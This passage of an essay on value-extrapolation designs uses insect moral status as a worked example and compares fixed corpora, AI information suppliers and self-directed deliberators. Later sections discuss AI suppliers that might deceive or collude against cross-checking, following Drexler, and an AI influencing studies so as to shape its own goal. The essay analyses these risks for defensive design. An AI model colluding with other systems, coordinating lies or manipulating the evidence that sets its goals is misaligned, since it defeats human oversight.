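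The preference for agreeable evidence was also weaker when the available information was of low quality. Better arguments are more threatening when they oppose a person's view and more reassuring when they support it. This is a problem for an extrapolation, because improving the deliberators' library could strengthen this preference. Questions about who counts morally also tend to involve the values people are most attached to.

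The most useful result for a designer is that the preference reversed when opposing information served a current goal, as when someone preparing for a debate needs to know the other side's arguments. Deliberators could use this by giving some copies the job of rebutting whatever the group currently believes. This seems a good remedy for a bias towards one of two known positions, but it won't help with a position that nobody has thought of, because nobody will prepare to debate it.

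### Dropping the better option after bad luck

Inquirers without any bias can also go wrong together. Zollman (2007) used a model from economics to study how scientists should share their results. In the model, they repeatedly choose between two options. They know how often option A succeeds but not whether B is better or worse. As *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes it, each scientist tests the option she favours, shares the result with her contacts, and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule on all the results she has seen. If B is better but they all come to favour A, nobody tests B again, so they get no further evidence about it and the mistake becomes permanent.

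An invented example shows why sharing results can make this more likely. Ten researchers can study insects with a familiar method that gives a usable result half the time, or with a new one. The new method works two-thirds of the time, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either two-thirds or one-third. They start with odds of 2 to 1 that the new method is the better one. Each success with it doubles those odds and each failure halves them, and the researchers use it until the odds fall below even.

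A researcher working alone gives up on the new method if her failures ever outnumber her successes by two, which happens with probability 1/4. If ten researchers work separately, the probability that all of them give up is (1/4)^10, about one in a million. Those who persist end up with overwhelming evidence, which they can show to the others. If the ten instead pool every result as it arrives, they all hold the same beliefs, so if one gives up, they all do. They give up after the first round if four or fewer of their ten attempts succeed, which has a probability of 0.077.

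The separate researchers are reliable but slow, because about a quarter of them keep using the worse method until somebody tells them it is worse. In Zollman's simulations, too, communities whose members knew less about one another's results were sometimes more reliable but took longer to reach the right answer.

Zollman (2009) applied the model to stomach ulcers. Bacteria cause most of them, and some doctors suspected as much early in the twentieth century. On the usual account, a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer suggested that no bacteria live in the stomach, so researchers dropped the idea for decades. Zollman argues that the idea might have survived if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if each theory had had a few stubborn defenders.

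Later work weakens both the history and the general lesson. Radomski, Šešelja and Kim (2021), in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, searched the earlier medical literature and concluded that doctors had abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. If so, slowing the spread of his paper would not have saved the theory. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) varied the numbers in Zollman's model and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, such as when there are few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options. Otherwise it mostly causes delay. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that measures to keep scientists exploring can do harm by postponing agreement on a theory that works.

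Whether insects matter morally is probably a hard problem in this sense, since good evidence is scarce. Even so, deliberators don't need to withhold information from one another. The researchers in these models get stuck because they never test an option they think is worse. A group that spent 1 per cent of its effort on abandoned options would keep learning about them and eventually discover its mistake. Deliberators with unlimited time can easily do this.

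Copies of one person have a special weakness here because they start out alike. Zollman's scientists differ because they have had different luck, whereas fifty runs of Leake's user start with the same mind on the same morning. If they all open the same paper first, they will probably all reject the same idea for the same reason. The user has to create variety deliberately, by giving each run a different starting point. Pressure to agree would reduce that variety faster. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) reports that, in its version of the model, a community is generally less likely to agree on the truth when its members like to act as their neighbours do.

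### Refusing to know

A deliberator may know that she could get the answer to a question and decide not to look. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call this deliberate ignorance. Kornhauser's example is a woman whose relative has Huntington's disease and who chooses not to find out whether she carries the gene.

Choosing not to learn something can be reasonable. Some information isn't worth obtaining, and some of it distorts judgment. A double-blind trial hides from doctors and patients who is taking the drug, because people cannot fully disregard this even when they try. Some orchestras hold blind auditions for the same reason. A panel deciding on cricket farming might likewise hide from its members whether they own farms.

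A blinded drug trial hides who took the drug regardless of the results, but an insect farmer who refuses to read about pain because he might have to close his farm is avoiding one particular conclusion. If the extrapolation respects his refusal, the AI learns what he wants while he is ignorant of something relevant, and it could have learned the same thing by asking him today.

Facts and experiences that would change a person's values fall between these cases. In *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer et al. consider only information that takes little or no money or effort to get. Standard models of rational choice give no reason to refuse such information, but they assume that the person's values stay the same. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic.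 Suppose an altruist expects the novel to give her useful ideas worth 1 unit, but also expects a 30 per cent chance of a conversion that she counts as a loss of 10. By her present values, reading it has an expected value of 1 − (0.3 × 10) = −2, even if the book is free.

Someone who directs her own inquiry may read a novel that changes her values in a way she would have called brainwashing beforehand but describes afterward as having her eyes opened. She could have a copy of herself read it first, but the copy might become an egoist and recommend the novel. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message, as a drug might. Carlsmith finds this test helpful but too narrow. People grow attached to whatever town they are born in, which seems harmless even though it would happen with any town, and some dangerous ideas might persuade only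 because of their content.

The designers have to decide whether the deliberators may refuse information. Allowing refusal lets a person who dislikes inquiry make a comfortable false belief permanent on the first day, but forbidding it means that someone has to take in material they would rather avoid, such as a novel.

### How the order of learning changes the reader

Two deliberators can read everything in the same store and still disagree because they read it in a different order. This can't happen to the insect panel as long as it only updates a probability, because ten factors multiplied together give the same odds in any order. Order may matter, however, when a panel updates its values. Suppose a panel starts by giving insects' interests a weight of 1, a philosophy book adds 3 to that weight, and a film doubles whatever the weight is at the time. The panel ends with a weight of 8 if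 it reads the book first and 5 if it watches the film first.

| Order | Starting weight | After the first item | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book, then film | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Film, then book | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If the panel would ban insect farming at a weight of 6 or more, the order decides the matter.

David Sobel's 1994 paper "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" raises a deeper version of this problem. An idealized adviser has to know what it is like to live many different lives. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows little about other ways of living. An adviser who remembers a dozen other lives cannot experience that life as he does. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But nobody knows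 how a person would react to so many memories at once, or why her reaction should carry any authority.

Rosati's 1995 paper "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" argues that the adviser has to judge each new experience with the traits she has at the time, which earlier experiences have already altered. Nothing guarantees that the person she has become at any stage is the right one to compare her experiences.

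Leake's design resembles Sobel's second arrangement, except that the user never recovers her memories of the earlier runs. This protects her from being flooded with memories, but the notes she gets instead may convey very little of what it was like to spend a day watching insects die, which is Velleman's complaint about representation again.

The best practical answer is to try many orders and see which conclusions recur. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but a random sample of a thousand would estimate the share that lead to support for a ban to within about 3 percentage points. If 97 per cent of orders lead to the same conclusion, the choice of order hardly matters. Carlsmith allows that reflection may converge in this way. Even if it doesn't, he expects nearly all his plausible idealized selves to agree on some things, such as not devoting their resources to eating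 bricks.

This reassures me about bricks, but less about insects. If 55 per cent of orders favour a ban, the designers need a rule for what the AI should do, and "follow the majority", "do nothing irreversible" and "give insects partial weight" would lead to quite different worlds. Sampling also requires a list of items to shuffle, which self-directed deliberators don't have, because what they read on the second day depends on what interested them on the first.

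### Why obey any of these people?

Carlsmith has a more general doubt, which would remain even if deliberation always ended in the same place. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the actual Joe lacks the concepts to understand. The actual Joe would prefer happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have gone badly wrong, and it is hard to say what would settle the question.

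Carlsmith considers several ways to pick the idealization that counts and raises problems for each. If we look for a procedure that is best whatever anyone's attitudes are, including vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood in it brings in value judgments that the facts do not supply. If we use the procedure that the person actually favours, that choice is immune from the criticism that idealization was supposed to allow, and people are often torn about which procedure to favour. If we use whichever procedure the idealized person would approve, the bar is far too low, because someone whom an attacker had brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

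Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that one can proceed in small steps, much like his chain of delegates. A person busy fending off a catastrophe can reasonably trust a version of herself who is safe and has time to think, and that version can approve the next step. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reasonable way to think about deferring to someone else.

The small steps answer the puppy problem better than a single leap does, because the actual Joe can understand at least the first few people in the chain. But Christiano grants that after a few steps have fixed the most obvious problems, the deliberators still face hard questions about which idealizations are best. He also thinks that even the simple steps involve values, because a person has conflicting desires and an early step may strengthen some of them at the expense of others.

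Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisers whom he may follow or ignore. This works for a person who hears the advice and then decides. It helps less with designing an AI that acts directly on the deliberators' output, because the actual person cannot reject that output. A designer who accepts Carlsmith's view has a reason to let the person reject it, and would then have to decide how much an uninformed person may veto.

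### Drift in a self-made world

The person in Christiano's 2012 design must build her own surroundings, so her first choices influence all the later ones. Early critics worried that someone shut away for a century to answer a moral question might become resentful or ill and answer out of spite. They also worried that someone with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion and never get round to the question. Christiano replied that she would start by creating a pleasant workplace and colleagues, but he accepted that her values might change in other ways. For instance, he expected that a person who found out she was hypothetical would revise her view of how much hypothetical people matter.

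Her surroundings can also bias what she reads, even if she has no preference for agreeable evidence. Hart and colleagues describe an older review's finding that people in everyday life mostly encounter views they share because those views are more common around them. A deliberator who fills her world with copies of herself and colleagues she likes creates these conditions herself, and the resulting agreement may feel to her like a consensus.

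Small risks add up over a long inquiry. Suppose each run of Leake's user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of introducing a serious change in values. If nobody corrects these changes, the chance of at least one over the 100,000 runs she would need to read ten million documents is about 63 per cent. If later runs reversed 99 per cent of them, the chance that at least one would remain is about 1 per cent. The result depends on whether the user in a later run, who has inherited the notes, can still tell that something has changed.

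Conversations between copies of a language model offer a limited analogy. The AI company Anthropic let two copies of Claude converse without a task. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that in 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Many conversations then moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual themes. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In tests that gave the models a particular task or role, the pattern still appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions.

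Copies with the same tendencies can evidently reinforce them until the conversation ends up somewhere nobody chose. But these copies mostly had no question to answer, brought in no new evidence, and had nobody assigned to object. They were also language models, whose conversational habits are weak evidence of how a person would behave over a thousand years. The result is a reason to include disagreement and outside material in a long deliberation, but it is weak evidence of how often a deliberation would drift without them.

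### Searches that find persuasive errors

Brute-force search helps deliberators find questions they would never have thought of, but it also finds arguments that convince them for bad reasons. Suppose a deliberator searches a million possible arguments for one that she finds convincing. Ten are sound, and each of these has a 90 per cent chance of convincing her. The rest are unsound, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of convincing her. On average, about 9 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones would convince her. If the search returns one of these at random, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of being sound, even though she would reject 99.99 per cent of the unsound arguments. An ordinary reader with the same judgment does much better, because she reads arguments that other people had some reason to write down.

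In the Arbital essay, Christiano describes an extreme case in which reading an answer *V* always leads you to answer your own question with *V*. If the function *J* returns *V* to every question, you consult *J*, read *V* and write *V*. So *J* = *R*^*J*, and by definition *V* is your considered judgment about everything, including whether insects matter and what the AI should do.

Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because you can answer some questions without consulting *J* and would probably not answer those with *V*. It is also possible that no such text exists. He is more concerned about milder versions, in which a misleading answer changes somewhat as it spreads from one question to related ones. Brute-force searches and questions that depend on one another in a circle make this more plausible.

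He replies that deliberators can be extremely careful. Before each action, they can ask whether it might introduce an error. They can repeat a comparison in several ways, ask whether reading an answer would lead them to make a mistake, and divide the work into very small pieces. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where what matters is whether checking removes errors faster than it creates them.

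Suppose each faulty answer produces one more faulty answer per round, and checks then remove a share *c* of the total. Each round multiplies the number of faulty answers by 2 × (1 − *c*). If the checks catch 60 per cent, that number falls by a fifth each round and the errors die out, but if they catch 40 per cent, it grows by a fifth and the errors eventually take over. A modest improvement in checking can therefore determine whether the deliberation is sound or worthless.

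Slow checking should work well against slips, because a tired person's mistake is usually obvious to someone rested. It should work less well against answers that survived a search because they convince people like the checker. For those answers *c* may be far below its average, and they are also the most likely to spread. Christiano is optimistic that enough scrutiny would catch every plausible failure of this kind, but he offers this as an intuition, without proof.

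If scrutiny were not enough, he would restrict deliberators to questions whose chains of dependence always end, as a game of chess does. *V* could not then sustain itself through circular dependence. The restriction would also rule out some ordinary moral reasoning, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about cases to fit each other. A panel thinking about insects would have to settle either its principles or its judgments first and not revise them afterward.

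## One question run through all three designs, and their combinations

As before, six of the ten findings about insects are favourable and four are unfavourable. Each favourable finding doubles the odds that insects' interests count, and each unfavourable one halves them. A panel that reads all ten ends at a probability of 0.80. Because we know this is the right answer, we can run the same question through all three designs and see how each goes wrong.

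### How each design gets the answer wrong

Suppose the designers lock a fixed corpus when only five of the findings exist, two favourable and three unfavourable. The panel reads all five and ends at odds of 2^(2 − 3), or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 0.33. Running the deliberation again gives the same result.

A neutral independent supplier has all ten findings but gives the panel only four, chosen at random. Of the 210 possible sets, 15 contain four favourable findings and 80 contain three, so the panel ends at 0.80 or more in 95 cases. It ends at 0.50 in 90 cases and at 0.20 or less in 25.

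Self-directed deliberators can also reach all ten findings. They read in random order and stop when one side leads by two, which puts them at 0.80 or 0.20. The first two findings are both favourable with probability 6/10 × 5/9, or 35/105, and both unfavourable with probability 4/10 × 3/9, or 14/105. With the remaining probability of 56/105, they read one of each and continue with five favourable and three unfavourable findings left. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

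| Findings read | Stop at 0.80 | Stop at 0.20 | Still reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 35 | 14 | 56 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 22 | |

These deliberators read 4.1 findings on average, about as many as the supplier passes on. But their stopping rule never leaves them at even odds, so they always reach a firm answer, which is wrong in 22 of 105 cases.

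These results are no basis for ranking the designs, because each depends on an invented detail. A corpus locked when five favourable and three unfavourable findings existed would give exactly 0.80. A supplier that forwarded every finding would make no error. Deliberators who waited for a lead of three would end on the wrong side in only 10 of 210 cases, but would read 7.3 findings on average.

On this question, the corpus produces a constant error, the supplier produces a random one, and the deliberators produce one that depends on when they stop. Repeating the deliberation therefore won't always reveal the error. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back when an extrapolated wish has a large spread. Repeated runs with the supplier would range from 0.06 to 0.94, so the AI would hold back, but runs with the stale corpus would all agree, so it would go ahead.

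Averaging the runs would not correct the supplier's error either, because the average probability over all 210 sets is 0.61. The designers would have to pool the findings from several runs and let one panel read them together.

| Design | Staleness | Hidden choices | Loss of relevant knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed corpus | Grows with time, because nothing enters after the lock | Mostly made once, in the date, the admission rule and the search software, so outsiders could inspect them before the lock | Includes everything discovered later or never written down, because the corpus holds only existing documents |
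| Independent supplier | Low if it keeps learning and reports what it believes, but high if it repeats what outdated evaluators believed | Recur with every answer, because the supplier must judge relevance, length and how literally to read the question | Occurs when the supplier leaves a fact out, or when the designers forbid a question to keep its incentives clean |
| Self-directed inquiry | Depends on the sources, because choosing what to read does not update them | Lie in the choice of person, starting conditions and stopping rule, because these shape every later choice | Occurs when a question never comes to mind or the deliberators stop too early |

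### Searching a locked archive

Since the designs fail in different ways, a designer might combine them. Christiano's 2012 proposal already gives a person an unlimited computer and access to any files the designers include. Those files could be a locked archive, so that nobody has to guess in advance which documents she will need and the AI cannot add any.

Locking the archive also helps with a weakness of self-directed inquiry. A closed archive is finite, so deliberators with enough time can read all of it and find facts they would never have thought to ask about. They also have a complete list of items to shuffle, which they need to test whether reading order changes their conclusion.

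The archive still goes out of date, and a search that stops early adds a second error. Suppose the deliberators search the corpus of five findings and stop once one side leads by two. The two favourable and three unfavourable findings can come in ten equally likely patterns. Five of these end at a probability of 0.20 and four at 0.33. The remaining one starts with both favourable findings and ends at 0.80. That is the right probability, but only because the two errors cancel. Reading the whole archive would avoid the second error but leave the panel at 0.33.

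The designer must now also choose how the deliberators search. The designer could avoid ranking the results by requiring them to read everything, but a person who reads ten million documents must rely on notes or an enlarged memory, and somebody has to specify which.

### Asking several suppliers

Deliberators could question several suppliers and compare their answers. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a similar way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that might each be deceptive. Some systems would propose answers, and others would look for errors in them.

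The obvious objection is that the systems might collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later post that adapts this part of the report, Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few systems, similar histories and objectives, free communication, and repeated decisions that the others can observe. A designer can reverse each of these, for example by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, restricting the messages between them, and making collusion fail if even one system refuses to join. Drexler argues that these measures are practical and would often improve the answers anyway.

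This works well against a supplier that lies, provided the others can recognise the lie. But suppliers can also make the same mistake without colluding, and restricting their messages doesn't prevent that. If they all read the same journals, an insect farmer's planted studies will mislead all of them.

Shared mistakes can make suppliers agree more often while making their agreement less reliable. Suppose the panel asks three suppliers a yes-or-no question about injured larvae, and each supplier is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree 52 per cent of the time, and they are wrong in only 1.5 per cent of those cases. Now suppose that errors in a standard textbook mislead all three on 10 per cent of questions, and that each independently gets one in nine of the rest wrong. Each is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but all three now agree 73 per cent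 of the time and are wrong in 14 per cent of those cases. Adding more suppliers that use the textbook cannot bring the error rate of a majority vote below 10 per cent.

### How far language models share their errors

Current language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

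Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with the same basic architecture, where the researchers knew it. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Better suppliers would make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers might therefore catch a smaller share of those that remained. When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

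Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. By this formula, no number of equally similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

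The nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach about 94 per cent, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11 per cent of that shortfall. Human annotators were more independent, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes depending on the dataset.

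Kohli counts an answer as right if it matches the majority of 100 annotators, but people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The same objection is stronger for a question like whether insects' interests count, because nobody has a verified answer to check against.

Other tests also show that extra models add little independent information, but their results differ on whether a panel outperforms its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every single judge. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family was worth more than adding another prompt for the same model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian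 Law?* (2026), by contrast, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, so the majority often outvoted a model that had answered correctly. This suggests that deliberators should investigate disagreements rather than settle them by counting votes. They would still miss cases where every supplier was wrong. They might also find the majority persuasive, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

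### Whether shared training data is to blame

The evidence that shared training data causes shared errors is indirect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By Kohli's formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could explain the correlation, but does not test them separately.

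The figure of 0.77 may also overstate what the models have in common. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. By this measure, two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every question.

Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of human forecasters on questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared. Both groups tended to err in the same subjects, which would make sense if the models had learned human biases from human text. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, so it is only a hint. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) provides another hint. It found that four models misdescribe the same features of the world's writing systems in the same direction, although historians could dispute some of the answers it counts as correct.

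A direct test would vary the training text and keep everything else the same. Researchers could compare Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1930, with the modern model its developers built on the same architecture. They could ask both models the same factual questions and count how often the models made the same mistake. If the pair shared far fewer errors than two models trained on modern text, the training data would be the likely cause.

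Even without such a test, designers have reason to give suppliers different sources as well as different programs. One supplier might use only laboratory records and another only field observations, so that an error in one would not automatically reach the other. But each would have less information, and someone would have to decide how to divide the sources.

### Letting the suppliers talk

Suppliers may do better if they can discuss their answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, gave small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google photographs of a jar and asked how many disks it held. Each model answered alone, then groups of three exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. The groups' final answers had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of their members'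 first answers. Discussion also helped more than just showing the models one another's numbers.

Similar groups did better after discussion when they reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI's work and forecast football results. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. This is some reason to doubt that fifty runs of Leake's user would correct one another, although copies of a person might behave differently from copies of a small language model.

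*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise treats agreement between independently trained models as a useful check on reasoning problems, and predicts that the check's usefulness depends on how much the models' errors differ. So shared errors make cross-checking less useful, but not worthless.

Letting suppliers discuss their answers conflicts with Drexler's advice to restrict communication, because suppliers that can explain their reasons to one another can also coordinate a lie. The deliberators could ask each supplier to answer alone, record the answers, and only then let the suppliers talk, as Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did. A supplier that changed its answer would have to give a reason, which the deliberators could check. If the suppliers shared a mistake, their first answers would still agree.

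Asking several suppliers also reduces the loss from selection, if they select differently. If three suppliers each pass on four of the ten findings at random, the panel reads 7.8 different findings on average. If all three use the same ranking of relevance, it reads the same four findings three times. Comparing the answers would not reveal the loss, because suppliers that leave out the same finding do not contradict one another. Choosing suppliers with opposed interests can help, because one then has a reason to look for what another leaves out. The designers must also choose which suppliers to include and what the panel should do when they disagree.

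### Requesting later evidence

Another combination keeps the archive locked but lets the deliberators request later evidence under a rule that the designers set when they lock the archive. The rule would specify what kinds of evidence the deliberators may request, how many requests they may make and who obtains the results. After reading the archive, they would submit their requests, receive the results and deliberate again.

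A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation*, the online discussion of Christiano's 2012 design, doubted that anyone could write a self-contained description of the world or of human values, and thought that making observations had to be part of the solution. Published proposals already include some ways to do this. Christiano's considered-judgment machine keeps adding observations to its records, and Leake and Persson suggest that the AI might fetch some data when it first needs it.

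A request for information lets the deliberators reconsider after an unexpected finding, which a conditional instruction such as "protect insects if they can suffer" does not. If a study found that crickets guard one another's wounds, the deliberators could consider what that meant, even if their original instructions didn't cover it. A request also brings in less new material than a scheduled update of the whole corpus.

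In the insect case, the corpus locked at five findings omits four favourable findings and one unfavourable one. Suppose the panel can request some of the omitted findings but cannot tell beforehand which are favourable.

| Later findings admitted | Panel's final probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 (4 chances in 5) or 0.20 (1 in 5) |
| 2 | 0.67 (3 in 5) or 0.33 (2 in 5) |
| 3 | 0.80 (2 in 5) or 0.50 (3 in 5) |
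| 4 | 0.89 (1 in 5) or 0.67 (4 in 5) |
| 5 | 0.80 |

With one to four requests, the corpus's constant error becomes random, and a single request can make the panel's answer worse. The limit on requests is therefore a hidden choice, and so is the definition of admissible evidence, which could exclude findings about behaviour just as a narrow test for suffering would.

The panel also has to know what to ask for. The designers could send it the titles of all later papers, which would help it ask about discoveries it could not have imagined. But titles are a form of presentation, and the people who write them may want the panel's attention.

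Every request also gives the AI a chance to influence its own goal. If it can predict that the panel will ask about crickets' wounds, it can try to influence the studies on that subject. Armstrong says that this problem can be fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but that such a design may be too restrictive.

The wording of the rule can reduce this danger. The rule could limit the panel to asking about experiments that finished before anyone switched on the AI, though the panel would still need honest reports of them. For research that nobody has done yet, the rule could refer to what a study would have found if nobody had switched on the AI, like the instruction about the envelope.

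That protection also deprives the panel of some knowledge. Suppose the AI helps farmers breed a new kind of cricket, and the panel wants to know whether it feels pain. In a world where nobody switched on the AI, the cricket might not exist, and there would be no study of it to report. The designers would have to either let in evidence from the world the AI had changed or leave the panel ignorant of an animal that exists because of the AI.
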